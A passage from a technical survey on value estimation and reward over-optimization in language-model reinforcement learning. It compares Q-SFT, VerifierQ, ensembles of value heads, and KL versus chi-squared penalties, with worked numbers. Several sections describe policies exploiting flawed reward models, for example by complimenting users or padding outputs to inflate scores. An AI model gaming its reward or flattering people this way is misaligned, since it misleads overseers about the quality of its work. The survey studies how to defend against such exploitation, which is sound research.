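BSPO uses the data model's probability only for a yes-or-no decision, whereas *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) multiplies the value by that probability. Hong, Dragan and Levine mainly wanted to avoid adding a value head, which starts from random weights and can't use the next-token probabilities that a language model learned in pretraining. Q-SFT stores the values in those probabilities instead.

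It needs total rewards between 0 and 1. For each token in the data, ordinary fine-tuning puts a target probability of 1 on that token. Q-SFT puts the token's estimated value there and spreads the remainder equally over the rest of the vocabulary. If a token appears with frequency f(a) after a prefix and has a value of Q, the model learns a probability of about f(a) · Q. When this probability enters a later training target, Q-SFT divides it by f(a), estimated with a second, normally fine-tuned model, to recover the value:

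target = r + γ · max over a′ of p(a′ | h′) / f(a′ | h′)

Hong and colleagues prove that, without sampling error, the learned probability p lies between f(a) · Q and Q for every token whose value is not negligible, and they describe p as a conservative estimate of the value. Dividing p by the token's estimated frequency removes this conservatism from the training targets, but it can overestimate the value of unseen tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, spreading the remaining probability over the other tokens may give an unseen token a probability of 0.00001. If the second model estimates that token's frequency at 0.0000001, the ratio is 100, although no reward can exceed 1. An implementation that took the maximum over the whole vocabulary would need to limit this ratio.

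At decoding time, Q-SFT multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability by exp(w · p), without first dividing p by f(a). In the earlier example of common token A (99 percent, value 0.5) and rare token B (1 percent, value 0.9), Q-SFT stores about 0.495 for A and 0.009 for B. With guidance strength w = 10, the true values would raise B's probability from 1 to 36 percent, but the stored values lower it to less than 0.01 percent. BSPO would leave both values unchanged, because B's frequency is a hundred times the threshold.

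The experiments do not test this weakness directly. With GPT-2 medium, Q-SFT scored −13.1 on twenty questions, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. On chess and Wordle, Hong and colleagues started every model from random weights, so pretraining could not help. Q-SFT beat ILQL at chess, 0.15 to 0.09, but not at Wordle, where it scored −2.11 against −2.08. Q-SFT had a large advantage over ILQL when bigger pretrained models were trained on a tenth of the twenty questions data. These results support the claim that Q-SFT makes good use of pretraining, but they do not isolate any benefit from multiplying values by data probabilities.

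### VerifierQ: conservative values for reasoning steps

*VerifierQ* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) trains a verifier that scores the steps of a mathematical solution so that a developer can choose the best of many generated solutions. Here an action is a whole step, and, as with CHAI's utterances, there are too many possible steps to compute a maximum or a CQL penalty over all of them. *VerifierQ* instead applies expectile regression to recorded steps.

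After each step, the verifier predicts a plus or a minus sign, and the probability of the plus sign is the step's Q-value. To keep the Q-value between 0 and 1, the training target is half the sum of the step's own reward and the discounted value of what follows. The halving also limits how much overestimates accumulate. If every step adds the same error, the total stays below twice that error, however long the solution is. But the halving also reduces the weight of later rewards, to about 1/64 for the reward five steps ahead.

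The modified CQL term trains V on the difference between two expectile losses:

α · ( loss at τ₁ on the target policy's steps − loss at τ₂ on recorded steps )

Qi and colleagues choose a low τ₁ to reduce overestimated values gently, and a τ₂ of 0.9 to draw the estimate toward the best recorded steps. The formula does not clearly have this effect, because minimizing a subtracted squared error pushes V away from the recorded values. If both losses used the same steps and Q-values, with τ₁ at 0.3 and τ₂ at 0.9, the difference would always decrease as V fell, so the term would be pessimistic without drawing V toward the best recorded steps.

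The experiments used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to choose among 256 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, VerifierQ was more accurate than a conventional step-level reward model, majority voting and expectile learning without the CQL term. This suggests that the CQL term helped, whatever its exact mechanism. On the harder MATH problems, VerifierQ beat the conventional reward model, but every verifier did worse than majority voting. The best τ₁ was 0.3 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other.

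In a small case study, Qi and colleagues replaced important tokens in solutions with wrong ones. The conventional reward model generally gave the wrong tokens higher values than VerifierQ did. A support penalty should reduce this overvaluing of wrong tokens, but a few selected examples are not enough to measure how often it does.

### Beam search and Supervised Optimism Correction

At each step, beam search keeps the several partial texts with the highest total log-probability. In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that beam search exploits overestimated values even without a separate value head. They treat a fine-tuned model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, as implicit Q-values. The state value V is then the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over the vocabulary, and a token's log-probability is Q − V.

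If the reward arrives only at the end and is not discounted, the Q-value of each token should equal V of the next prefix. The intermediate terms then cancel in the sum of log-probabilities, leaving the Q-value of the last token minus V of the prompt. All candidates share the prompt, so beam search keeps those with the highest final Q-values, even when those values are too high because the model had little training on similar prefixes.

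The derivation does not show that logits measure correctness. Adding the same number to every logit after a prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, so fine-tuning does not determine that number, and one can always choose it to make the terms cancel. In this argument, an inflated Q-value therefore means only that the model gives too much probability to a partial text.

Supervised Optimism Correction (SOC) adds a loss that raises V on the prefixes of correct demonstrations. With the weight of 0.2 used in the main experiments, the combined loss for data token a is:

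0.8 · log Σ exp Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a)

If the 0.8 were 1, this would be ordinary cross-entropy, which has the same form as the CQL penalty. SOC therefore lowers the other tokens' logits less than cross-entropy does. The added loss raises each logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so the logit of a token at 90 percent rises nine times as fast as that of a token at 10 percent. This makes the model more confident in whatever token it already prefers after a demonstrated prefix, which increases the demonstrated token's lead if the model prefers it but slows the correction if the model prefers a wrong token.

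Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 10,300 correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at beam width 1 (greedy decoding) and at width 5.

| Test and beam width | Base model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, width 1 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K, width 5 | 58.7 | 54.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500, width 1 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| MATH-500, width 5 | 8.8 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
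| GaoKao, width 1 | 47.3 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| GaoKao, width 5 | 33.0 | 28.6 | 51.4 |

Without SOC, the wider search was much worse on all three tests. Most of SOC's gain comes from removing this loss, which greedy decoding also avoids. Compared with greedy decoding from the ordinary fine-tuned model, SOC with a beam of 5 scored 4.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 0.6 higher on GSM8K, but 0.5 lower on GaoKao. Zhang and colleagues also report that SOC outperformed both other models across a range of beam widths on GSM8K and MATH-500.

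The damage also depends on the model, and beam search does not always amplify errors. The smaller Qwen-2-1.5B base model solved 56.1 percent of GSM8K problems with a beam of 5, compared with 48.7 percent with greedy decoding.

### When probability is a poor guide to reliability

The best evidence for using probability as a guide comes from Dai and colleagues. They took responses from three plain PPO runs, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the small reward model and the gold model scored the same response higher. Guessing would produce agreement in 50 percent of comparisons. The two models agreed in 72 to 76 percent when every token was supported, but only 58 to 62 percent when the responses contained unsupported tokens.

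Length may explain part of this difference. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsupported, about 10 percent of 100-token responses will contain at least one, compared with 39 percent of 500-token responses. Plain PPO also drove responses toward the length limit, and reward models often overrate long answers. Even among supported responses, the reward model was wrong about a quarter of the time, so a policy can still find many errors to exploit.

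A token's probability may not reflect how reliable its value is. The probability depends on what the data's writers tended to write next, while the value's accuracy depends on how many similar texts have reward labels and whether those labels are right. ScoreLM starts from a pretrained language model, so it can give fluent text a high probability even if the preference data contain nothing like it. A response can also be very unusual even if every token is supported. Ten successive tokens with a probability of 0.001 each are all well above BSPO's threshold, but their joint probability is 10⁻³⁰.

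A common token can have a wrong value. Suppose that a reward model overrates responses that begin by complimenting the user. The compliment has a probability of 0.6 in the data and an estimated value of 0.8, but its true value is 0.3. A direct answer has a probability of 0.3 and a correctly estimated value of 0.6. BSPO changes neither value, so the policy learns to give compliments. Q-SFT stores each value multiplied by its probability, giving 0.48 and 0.18, which increases the compliment's mistaken advantage from 0.2 to 0.3. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model and does not address preferences that the reward model learned incorrectly.

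The opposite error occurs when a rare token has a correct value. The correct answer to a medical question may be the name of an uncommon disease that ScoreLM gives a probability of 0.00005. The reward model might still score the completed answer correctly, because it learned about the disease in pretraining. BSPO trains the critic toward −15 after that token, though the token would keep its full value if its probability were 0.00011. Prompts unlike the preference data make this problem worse, and Dai and colleagues warn that such a prompt may have no response that the reward model can score reliably.

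Lowering the threshold would allow the disease name, but it would also allow more text that the reward model can't score reliably. If the correct name and a wrong one have the same probability, no threshold can separate them.

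## Reading disagreement between value heads as a warning

If writers use a correct disease name and a wrong one equally rarely, a probability threshold treats the two names alike. A developer needs to know whether the learned value of each name is reliable, and can estimate this by training several value heads (an ensemble) for the same job and comparing their outputs.

Suppose five value heads start from different random weights. Training pulls all five toward the same value for a prefix if the dataset contains many similar prefixes with known rewards. If it contains none, the loss doesn't determine the value, so each head's output depends on its starting weights and on how it generalizes. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) relies on the same link between scarce data and uncertainty, but uses the uncertainty to guide a search, where it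 can also be a reason to explore.

In the disease example, the heads may all give the correct name a high value because the model learned about the disease in pretraining. A penalty on disagreement then leaves the token's value intact, even at a probability of 0.00005. If the heads' values for the wrong name have no such basis, they will probably differ, and the penalty will lower that name's value. The penalty can also lower the value of a common token if that value is uncertain, which neither the conservative penalty nor a support threshold can do.

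### Two rules for combining the heads

The minimum rule uses the lowest estimate that any head gives. The other common rule subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation between heads from their average:

Q_min(h, a) = lowest of Q₁(h, a), …, Qₙ(h, a)

Q_k(h, a) = mean of the Qᵢ(h, a) − k · (standard deviation of the Qᵢ(h, a))

Suppose that five heads estimate the value of token A as 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and that of token B as 0.40, 0.55, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. B has the higher mean, 0.73 to 0.60, but A has the higher minimum, 0.58 to 0.40. The standard deviations are 0.01 for A and 0.22 for B. If we subtract k standard deviations from the mean, A scores higher with k = 1, 0.59 to 0.51, but B scores higher with k = 0.5. If the true value of B is 0.9, choosing A out of pessimism means missing the better token.

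With two heads, the minimum equals the mean minus one standard deviation, because the standard deviation is half the gap between the two estimates. Adding heads makes the minimum more pessimistic. If the heads' errors are independent and Gaussian, the expected minimum is about 1.2 standard deviations below the true value with five heads and 1.5 with ten. A single head with an unusually low estimate can also suppress a good token. If the developer instead subtracts k standard deviations from the mean, they can add heads and keep k the same.

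*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation, a penalty also related to KL-regularized learning. The variance depends more strongly on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, the variance is a hundred times larger, so the same multiplier makes the penalty ten times larger relative to the rewards.

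### Separate networks and shared backbones

An ensemble of separate networks multiplies memory and computation by the number of members, and a decoder has to run every member at each token. Several heads that share one backbone, the language model underneath them, need little more memory and computation than a single head. ILQL uses this design, with two Q heads on the same GPT-2 small. The heads start from different random weights, but they receive the same internal representation of the prefix and learn from the same texts. If the backbone represents a strange text much like a good one, that representation misleads both heads, and they will probably make similar errors.

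*Beyond Markovian* (2025) reports two failed attempts to measure uncertainty about values with little compute. One trained several linear value heads on separate parts of the data. The other used a Bayesian form of LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's frozen weights. Neither captured the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, probably because the ensemble members still shared most of their parameters. The paper suggests that independent value models might work better but would require much more compute. It gives no measurements for these attempts, but they are direct evidence about value heads on language models.

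Separate networks can also be too similar if they start from the same pretrained model. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two small critics from one checkpoint of Qwen3-0.6B in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, with different heads but the same data. The critics' values were nearly identical, and averaging them barely improved the policy. In robotics, networks usually start from entirely random weights, so they differ more from the beginning.

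Liu and colleagues solved this by splitting the data. For each prompt, the policy generates many responses (32 in the published settings), and each critic trains on a different half of them. Both critics therefore train on every prompt but with different outcomes. Their values then differed clearly, and the policy improved more.

Splitting the data between critics gives each one fewer examples to learn from. Coste and colleagues trained every member of their ensembles on all the data because smaller training sets gave worse models. If a fixed dataset has only one response per prompt, a developer also can't split the responses to each prompt between critics. They would have to sample and score new responses, or divide the prompts between critics. Liu and colleagues avoided dividing the prompts because it can make critics overfit to different kinds of response.

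### Errors that every head shares

Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between heads. Suppose that each head's error has a standard deviation of 1 and that the correlation between any two heads is 0.8. The error of head i for a given token is then

errorᵢ = 0.89 · S + 0.45 · Dᵢ

where S is the same for all heads, Dᵢ is independent for each head, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the two weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The minimum acts only on the second term. With two heads it lowers the estimate by about 0.25 on average, and with ten heads by about 0.69. The shared part, with a standard deviation of 0.89, remains however many heads the developer adds.

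A decoder that searches the vocabulary can exploit this shared part. If all 50,000 tokens have the same true value, the highest estimate overstates it by the following amounts, in standard deviations of one head's error:

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Minimum of two heads | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Minimum of ten heads | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Mean of ten heads | 1.3 | 3.8 |

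Taking the minimum of ten heads removes nearly all of the overestimate when their errors are independent, but only about a quarter when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The search also favors the shared error more strongly, because differences between heads influence the choice less. For the token the decoder chooses, the shared error is about 3.4 with one head and about 3.6 with the minimum of ten.

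In the last column, most of the apparent advantage of the minimum of ten heads over the mean does not affect which token the decoder chooses. Taking the minimum lowers every token's estimate by about 0.69 on average, and a decoder that compares tokens ignores a deduction that is the same for all of them. Without this common deduction, the minimum would overstate the value by 3.9, slightly more than the mean. The minimum improves the ranking only when the heads disagree more about tokens with inflated values than about other tokens.

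A common deduction does matter in bootstrapped training, where the estimate becomes the target for the previous token. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per head, the overestimate grew by 0.42 per step. Taking the minimum of two heads with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce this to about 0.38. After ten steps the estimate would still be about 3.8 too high, compared with 4.2 without the minimum.

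The rule with k standard deviations has the same weakness. The heads' values have a standard deviation of only about 0.45 around their mean, while each head's error is more than twice as large. Increasing k penalizes visible disagreement more heavily but gives no information about S.

A conservative penalty can also remove the disagreement an ensemble relies on. If it lowers the values of unseen tokens in every head, the heads will tend to agree on low values for all of these tokens, even the good ones. A developer who wants to use disagreement to protect rare but good tokens therefore has reason to keep the penalty's weight α small.

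### What reward-model ensembles showed

For language models, researchers first tested ensembles of reward models rather than value heads. Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models and, as in the BSPO experiments, used a larger gold model to label the data and measure true quality. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither the ensemble's minimum score nor the variance penalty led to over-optimization, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

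In PPO training, which was a harder test, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimization, and this stronger penalty noticeably reduced the final quality. The ensemble therefore still needed a constraint to the reference model, but a much weaker one.

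Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but often gave their highest scores to different responses. When one reward model scored a response highest, others from the same pretraining run also gave it an inflated score, while those from different runs scored it much lower. Reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed therefore shared much of their error.

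On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored responses chosen by a single reward model above ordinary ones in 85.3 percent of cases on average. This rose to 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90 percent for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other rules, although the pessimistic rules had a slight advantage for smaller models on this task.

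Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds shared some errors, and PPO exploited them. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, about 50 percent of its answers used list format, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. When the reward was summary quality, summaries became twice as long and copied more from their source. When it was factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

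The difference in labels may explain why Coste and colleagues had better results. Randomly flipped labels do not favour any style, but human raters slightly preferred longer summaries. All the reward models learned to exaggerate this preference. Each study also measured quality partly with learned models, which can share errors with the models they judge.

Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less compute or have more varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted exploitation better than ensembles of linear heads on a shared backbone. This fits the idea that members need to differ in more than the final layer. But pessimistic rules have not always prevented over-optimization, and neither ensemble did in the BSPO experiments.

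### What the token-level experiments tested

ILQL learns token values from training targets that use the lower of two Q heads, but the results from Snell and colleagues do not isolate the effect of the minimum. They used two Q heads in all their reinforcement learning baselines as well, and they did not publish a version with one head or with the mean.

In ILQL, taking the minimum of the two heads also corrects little, because the targets already leave out unseen tokens and the heads are most likely to agree on the tokens that remain. Per-token CQL is a harder case because its target searches the whole vocabulary. It used the same pair of heads and still did clearly worse than ILQL on the dialogue task. The minimum may have prevented an even worse result, but it evidently did not make searching the vocabulary as safe as avoiding that search.

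Liu and colleagues compared taking the minimum of the critics' value estimates with taking the mean. Their method, Asymmetric PPO, uses small critics to train a larger policy on mathematics problems. In this comparison, the policy was Qwen3-8B and each critic had 1.7 billion parameters. The mean gave better results than the minimum, and using more than two critics brought no comparable further gain. Liu and colleagues conclude that overestimation is not a dominant problem in reinforcement learning for language models.

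The experiment is too weak a test of exploitation to support that conclusion. The published settings for policies of this size use λ = 1, so the critics' estimate is only a baseline. As with the ordinary PPO critic, an overestimate doesn't favour one next token over another, and new responses tend to correct it.

The mean would probably win such a comparison even if overestimation were a serious problem for decoders. A baseline should be close to the true value of the prefix because large errors make the policy's updates noisier. Suppose two critics make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical (root-mean-square) error of their mean is about 0.07, but that of their minimum is 0.1, the same as a single critic's, because the downward bias cancels the benefit of having two estimates. Liu and colleagues also leave tests with more random seeds to future work.

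Asymmetric PPO uses disagreement between critics for other purposes. It leaves the 20 percent of prefixes on which the critics agree most out of the policy update, on the grounds that there is little left to learn there. In an experiment that used each batch of responses four times, this raised the average score by about 6 points. It also stops encouraging varied next tokens at the 20 percent of prefixes on which the critics disagree most. Liu and colleagues found that the words affected were typically adverbs and interjections with little bearing on the reasoning. This suggests that disagreement can be informative, but the experiments do not test whether it identifies tokens whose values are too high.

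### When critic errors can affect the policy

Critic errors matter more when the policy's updates depend on the critic's predictions for later prefixes (bootstrapping). *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO, which has no critic and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. Wei, Pu and colleagues point out that larger batches of responses average out noise but leave the bias from bootstrapping. In their mathematics experiments, GRPO scored higher than heavily bootstrapped PPO at batch sizes of about 1,000 responses or more. When PPO relied less on bootstrapping, the two methods tied at the largest batch size. These results are consistent with harm from critic errors, but they do not distinguish overestimates from underestimates.

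The method in *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) relies on the critic much more than Asymmetric PPO does. The policy writes 16 continuations of a partial solution, each up to 10,000 tokens long. The critic predicts the final score after each continuation, and training makes those with above-average predictions more likely. These updates use λ = 0 and usually involve no observed reward, so an overestimated continuation becomes more likely even if it is bad. Wen and colleagues believe this is the first method to do this for language models trained on checkable answers. If so, earlier work on such training provides little evidence about exploitation of the critic.

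Wen and colleagues guard against critic errors by measuring them. After the policy completes its solutions to a problem, the training program compares the critic's prediction with their average score. Updates use the critic only for problems where this error is small. In one experiment, they removed the check on individual problems and kept only a check on the average error. The score on olympiad-level proofs fell from 13.56 to 13.10 percent over ten training steps, while a similar run with the individual checks reached 15.33 percent. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it suggests that the critic can do harm on some problems even when its average error is acceptable.

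Measured error includes the errors that all heads share, which disagreement misses. If ten heads all predict 0.8 and completed solutions score 0.3 on average, the heads do not disagree, but the measured error is 0.5. Measuring error requires the developer to generate complete answers and have a way to score them. Wen and colleagues also need to return to the same problems repeatedly, which they describe as the method's largest limitation. Their check covers the average outcome after a prefix, so it could still miss a single overvalued token.

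A simpler safeguard is to limit the critic's output to the range of possible rewards. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) does this because an ordinary linear head can predict values that no response could earn. It also trains the critic on observed outcomes to avoid learning errors from bootstrapped targets. With rewards from 0 to 1, the limit would prevent the earlier estimate of 4.2, but a head could still value a token at 0.95 when its true value is 0.3.

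No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly test pessimistic ensembles of token-value heads against exploitation. Such a test would decode with the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus k standard deviations of the same heads, and measure the true quality of the text as guidance strength increases. It would also need to compare heads on one backbone with networks from separate pretraining runs. If errors are largely shared, as the reward-model results suggest, the pessimistic rules should help at moderate guidance strength, then stop helping once most of the highest-valued tokens are ones that every head overrates.

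## Staying close to a reference model

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its heads share. Keeping the policy close to the reference model can limit the harm from such an error, because it doesn't require knowing which values are wrong. The constraint leaves the learned values unchanged and penalizes the policy for moving probability away from the reference model's choices. The developer already has the reference model, needs no estimate of uncertainty, and can change the strength of the constraint at decoding time.

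The constraint also applies at each token. The policy stays near the reference model where the learned values hardly differ between tokens, and departs from it only where a token's estimated advantage is large enough to outweigh the penalty for departing. The ensembles in Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments and ILQL's weakly penalized Q-values on Wordle both needed such a constraint to work well.

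### From a KL penalty to a decoding rule

The usual constraint is a penalty on KL divergence. After a prefix h, the policy π maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(h, a) − β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

where β, the KL coefficient, is the price in reward of one nat of divergence. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( Q(h, a) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(h, a) = β · log( π*(a) / π_ref(a) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this for Q in the objective leaves

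β · log Z − β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π*(a) )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy. It is also the steering rule from the first section, with w = 1/β. A developer who decodes with a guidance strength of 20 therefore applies a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

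Top-p filtering is a hard version of the same idea. It ranks tokens by their reference probability, keeps the smallest set from the top whose total reaches p, and removes the rest, however high their estimated values. It applies no penalty to the tokens it keeps. If the five possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.049 and 0.001, a filter with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, so the last can't be chosen even if its value is overestimated.

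The filter gives less protection when the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the model gives 1,000 surnames a probability of 0.001 each, the filter keeps 900 of them. A greedy decoder then picks the surname with the most overestimated value, which is about 3.2 standard deviations too high if the errors are independent and Gaussian. The filter also removes rare tokens with correct values, such as the uncommon disease name from the earlier example. A KL penalty would let that name through if its estimated advantage were large enough.

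### The price of one exploited token

Suppose that the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.001, that all tokens are equally good, and that the value head overestimates only this one. Raising its probability to 0.9 has a KL divergence of

0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.001) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats

At β = 0.05, the penalty for this move is 0.29 in reward. The move shifts 0.899 of the probability to the overvalued token, so the estimated gain exceeds the penalty once the overestimate is more than about 0.33. With rewards between 0 and 1, a value head could easily be that wrong about a token it was never trained on.

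The chi-squared divergence penalizes the same move much more heavily. It is the sum of (π(a) − π_ref(a))² / π_ref(a) over all tokens, the same distance that Kumar and colleagues found implicit in CQL. Here it is about 809. Papers on chi-squared penalties often use half this quantity, and at β = 0.05 the halved version subtracts about 20 from the reward, far more than any error could add. The table shows the probability that the best policy under each penalty gives to the overvalued token.

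| Overestimate | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 1.1% |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because chi-squared divergence is not measured in nats and a developer would tune β separately for each penalty. A fairer comparison is to divide each divergence by that of an ordinary move, such as raising a common token's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, which has a KL divergence of 0.79 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.7. The exploited token's divergence is about 7 times the ordinary move's under KL and about 470 times under chi-squared.

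The KL penalty is weak because it grows only with the logarithm of a token's rarity. At β = 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.001 under the reference model takes half of the policy's probability once its value is overestimated by 0.35. For a token a thousand times rarer, with a probability of one in a million, the overestimate has to be only twice as large, at 0.69.

Raising β to 0.2 would keep the first token's probability below half for any possible error, but it would also weaken the response to correct values. A true advantage of 0.1 would multiply a token's weight by 1.6, compared with 7.4 at β = 0.05.

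Neither divergence helps with a common token that has a wrong value. In the earlier example, the overrated compliment has a probability of 0.6, and the direct answer has a probability of 0.3 and an estimated value 0.2 lower. Always giving the compliment incurs a penalty of about 0.03 under KL and 0.02 under the halved chi-squared divergence, again at β = 0.05. Replacing the direct answers alone gains 0.06 in estimated value, which is more than either penalty, so neither would stop the policy from always giving the compliment.

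### When reward errors have heavy tails

With rewards between 0 and 1, an exploited token can gain at most 1. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when the learned score has no upper limit. They write the score as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the reference model's responses have very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high expected score with a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

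The construction picks out responses with extreme scores and makes them slightly more common. Suppose that scores have a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time raises its expected score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gets the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The divergence needed for this gain keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, where scores exceed t with probability exp(−t), the same gain requires about 15 nats at both thresholds.

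If true utility has a light tail, a small divergence from the reference model can change average utility only slightly. Utility then ends up no higher than the reference model's, even as the expected score grows without limit. The result also applies to language models because a policy that generates text token by token can produce any desired distribution over finished texts.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow under a fixed β, which could still raise utility. They are more worried about systems that hold the divergence near a target, as some developers do by adjusting β during training. A policy in such a system can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by letting its ordinary responses get worse. A bounded score rules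 out the unlimited case, so a value head that outputs only numbers between 0 and 1 avoids it, though not the exploited token described above.

A KL penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Suppose that both utility and error are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under the penalty raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of the gain in score comes from utility, however small β becomes. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the average error rises four times as fast as average utility, and only a fifth of the gain comes from utility, but stronger optimization still helps. Kwa and colleagues state the general result that, if errors are light-tailed and utility is unbounded, average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

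Independence is a demanding condition. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its errors on mediocre ones have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores will come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, because excellent responses are rarer than such errors. Selecting for higher scores then stops improving quality. Kwa and colleagues use a similar example to show that light tails and unbiased errors are not enough to prevent this.

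They also looked at the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. Little can be learned from samples of this size about events rarer than one in ten thousand, so they searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02. It would also have increased the KL divergence from Llama by about 13 nats, because Llama was extremely unlikely to write that sequence.

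This is fairly good evidence that these reward models do not have catastrophically heavy tails. But reward models do get over-optimized in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and utility are dependent. They conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has. They measured scores for complete texts, and a token-value head's errors on tokens absent from its data could be distributed differently.

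### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that developers should replace KL with a divergence that tracks how far reward estimates can be trusted. For any policy π, the average size of the reward error on its responses satisfies

average error under π ≤ √C · ε

Here ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference model's own responses, and C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y sampled from π. C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. A developer can measure ε on samples from the reference model, and C bounds how much the error can grow when the policy changes.

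If the exploited token's value is 0.33 too high and all others are correct, ε is only about 0.01, because the reference model chooses the token once in a thousand times. When the policy raises the token's probability to 0.9, C is 810 and the bound is 0.297, almost exactly the error under the new policy. The KL divergence of 5.9 nats does not show how large this error is.

To apply this in training, Huang and colleagues modify direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the closed-form solution. If a policy is optimal under the KL penalty, the reward for a response must be β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which response people preferred. Chi-squared preference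 optimization (χPO) changes one function:

log z becomes z + log z, where z = π(y) / π_ref(y)

The new term z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The method keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the inversion fails for those responses. The method also clips the difference between implied rewards.

The effect on rare responses is large. Suppose the data imply that one response is worth 0.35 more than another whose probability hasn't changed. At β = 0.05, DPO fits this difference by making the better response about 1,100 times as likely as under the reference model, while χPO makes it about 6 times as likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, the most a response's probability can be multiplied by is roughly 1 + 1/β under χPO (21 at this β) and exp(1/β) under KL (about 485 million).

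Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the shortfall of χPO relative to any comparison policy shrinks with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of preference pairs and C is specific to the comparison policy. The data therefore need to cover only the good policy used for comparison. Earlier results for DPO require the data to cover every policy that training might choose, because training could move toward any policy that looks good in the data. *SquareχPO* (2025), which adapts the method to privacy requirements and corrupted labels, attributes the difference to the pessimism that the added linear term introduces.

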